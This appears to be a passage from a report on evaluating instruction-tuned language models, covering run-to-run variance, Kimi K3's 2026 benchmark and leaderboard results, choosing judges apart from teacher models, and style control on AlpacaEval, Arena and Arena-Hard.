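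Training each model several times would make these comparisons more reliable. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* does this for its baseline, which it trains three times. On hard prompts, the baseline scored 21.03 with a standard deviation of 0.32, and used 7,149 tokens with a standard deviation of 123. A 0.3-point gain from a single run of a new method could therefore be due to chance.

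### Releases and leaderboards in 2026

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, was one of the strongest open-weight releases of 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that the model ranked second on the Vals AI index, third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and first in Frontend Code Arena.

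*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes the Intelligence Index as a composite of nine evaluations, on which K3 scored 57, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Claude Fable 5 60. This is much broader evidence than a single win rate, so a pleasing style is unlikely to account for K3's overall standing. But a composite may not show where a model's strengths lie, and with margins this small, the order could depend on how the index weights its parts. The separate scores are therefore more informative. These comparisons also involve finished models from different companies, so they help a user choose between models but can't show how much any of them owes to its instruction data.

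Krywko (2026) reported on 23 July, in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, that Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. The first outside scores must therefore have come from the version that Moonshot hosted. After the confusion over Llama 4 Maverick, it would be sensible to repeat a few of the tests on the downloadable weights.

NVIDIA's 2026 reports on Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron-Cascade 2 better document where the training answers came from because they name the teacher models, which helps an evaluator choose a judge. Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from OpenAI and Qwen models, so a model from either source would not be the safest judge. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, an evaluator should avoid judging with the teacher, GLM-5, or with the scoring model that picked the best answers.

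The main leaderboards cover the scoring steps better than the training steps. AlpacaEval gives raw and corrected win rates along with answer lengths, but its correction ignores formatting and its usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is now old. The Arena publishes rankings with and without style control. Neither leaderboard records who wrote a model's training answers, so readers have to find that in the developer's report.

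Arena-Hard's style control is easy to apply to new chat models, though not always to base models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports win rates with and without style control for a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning in several ways. It also reports the mean and median lengths of the answers and the share that reached the 4,096-token limit. Style control lowered the win rates of the models trained on open-ended requests by 2.4 to 2.9 points but left the ranking unchanged. The base model has no corrected score because its answers lacked the data on length and formatting that the official software needs.
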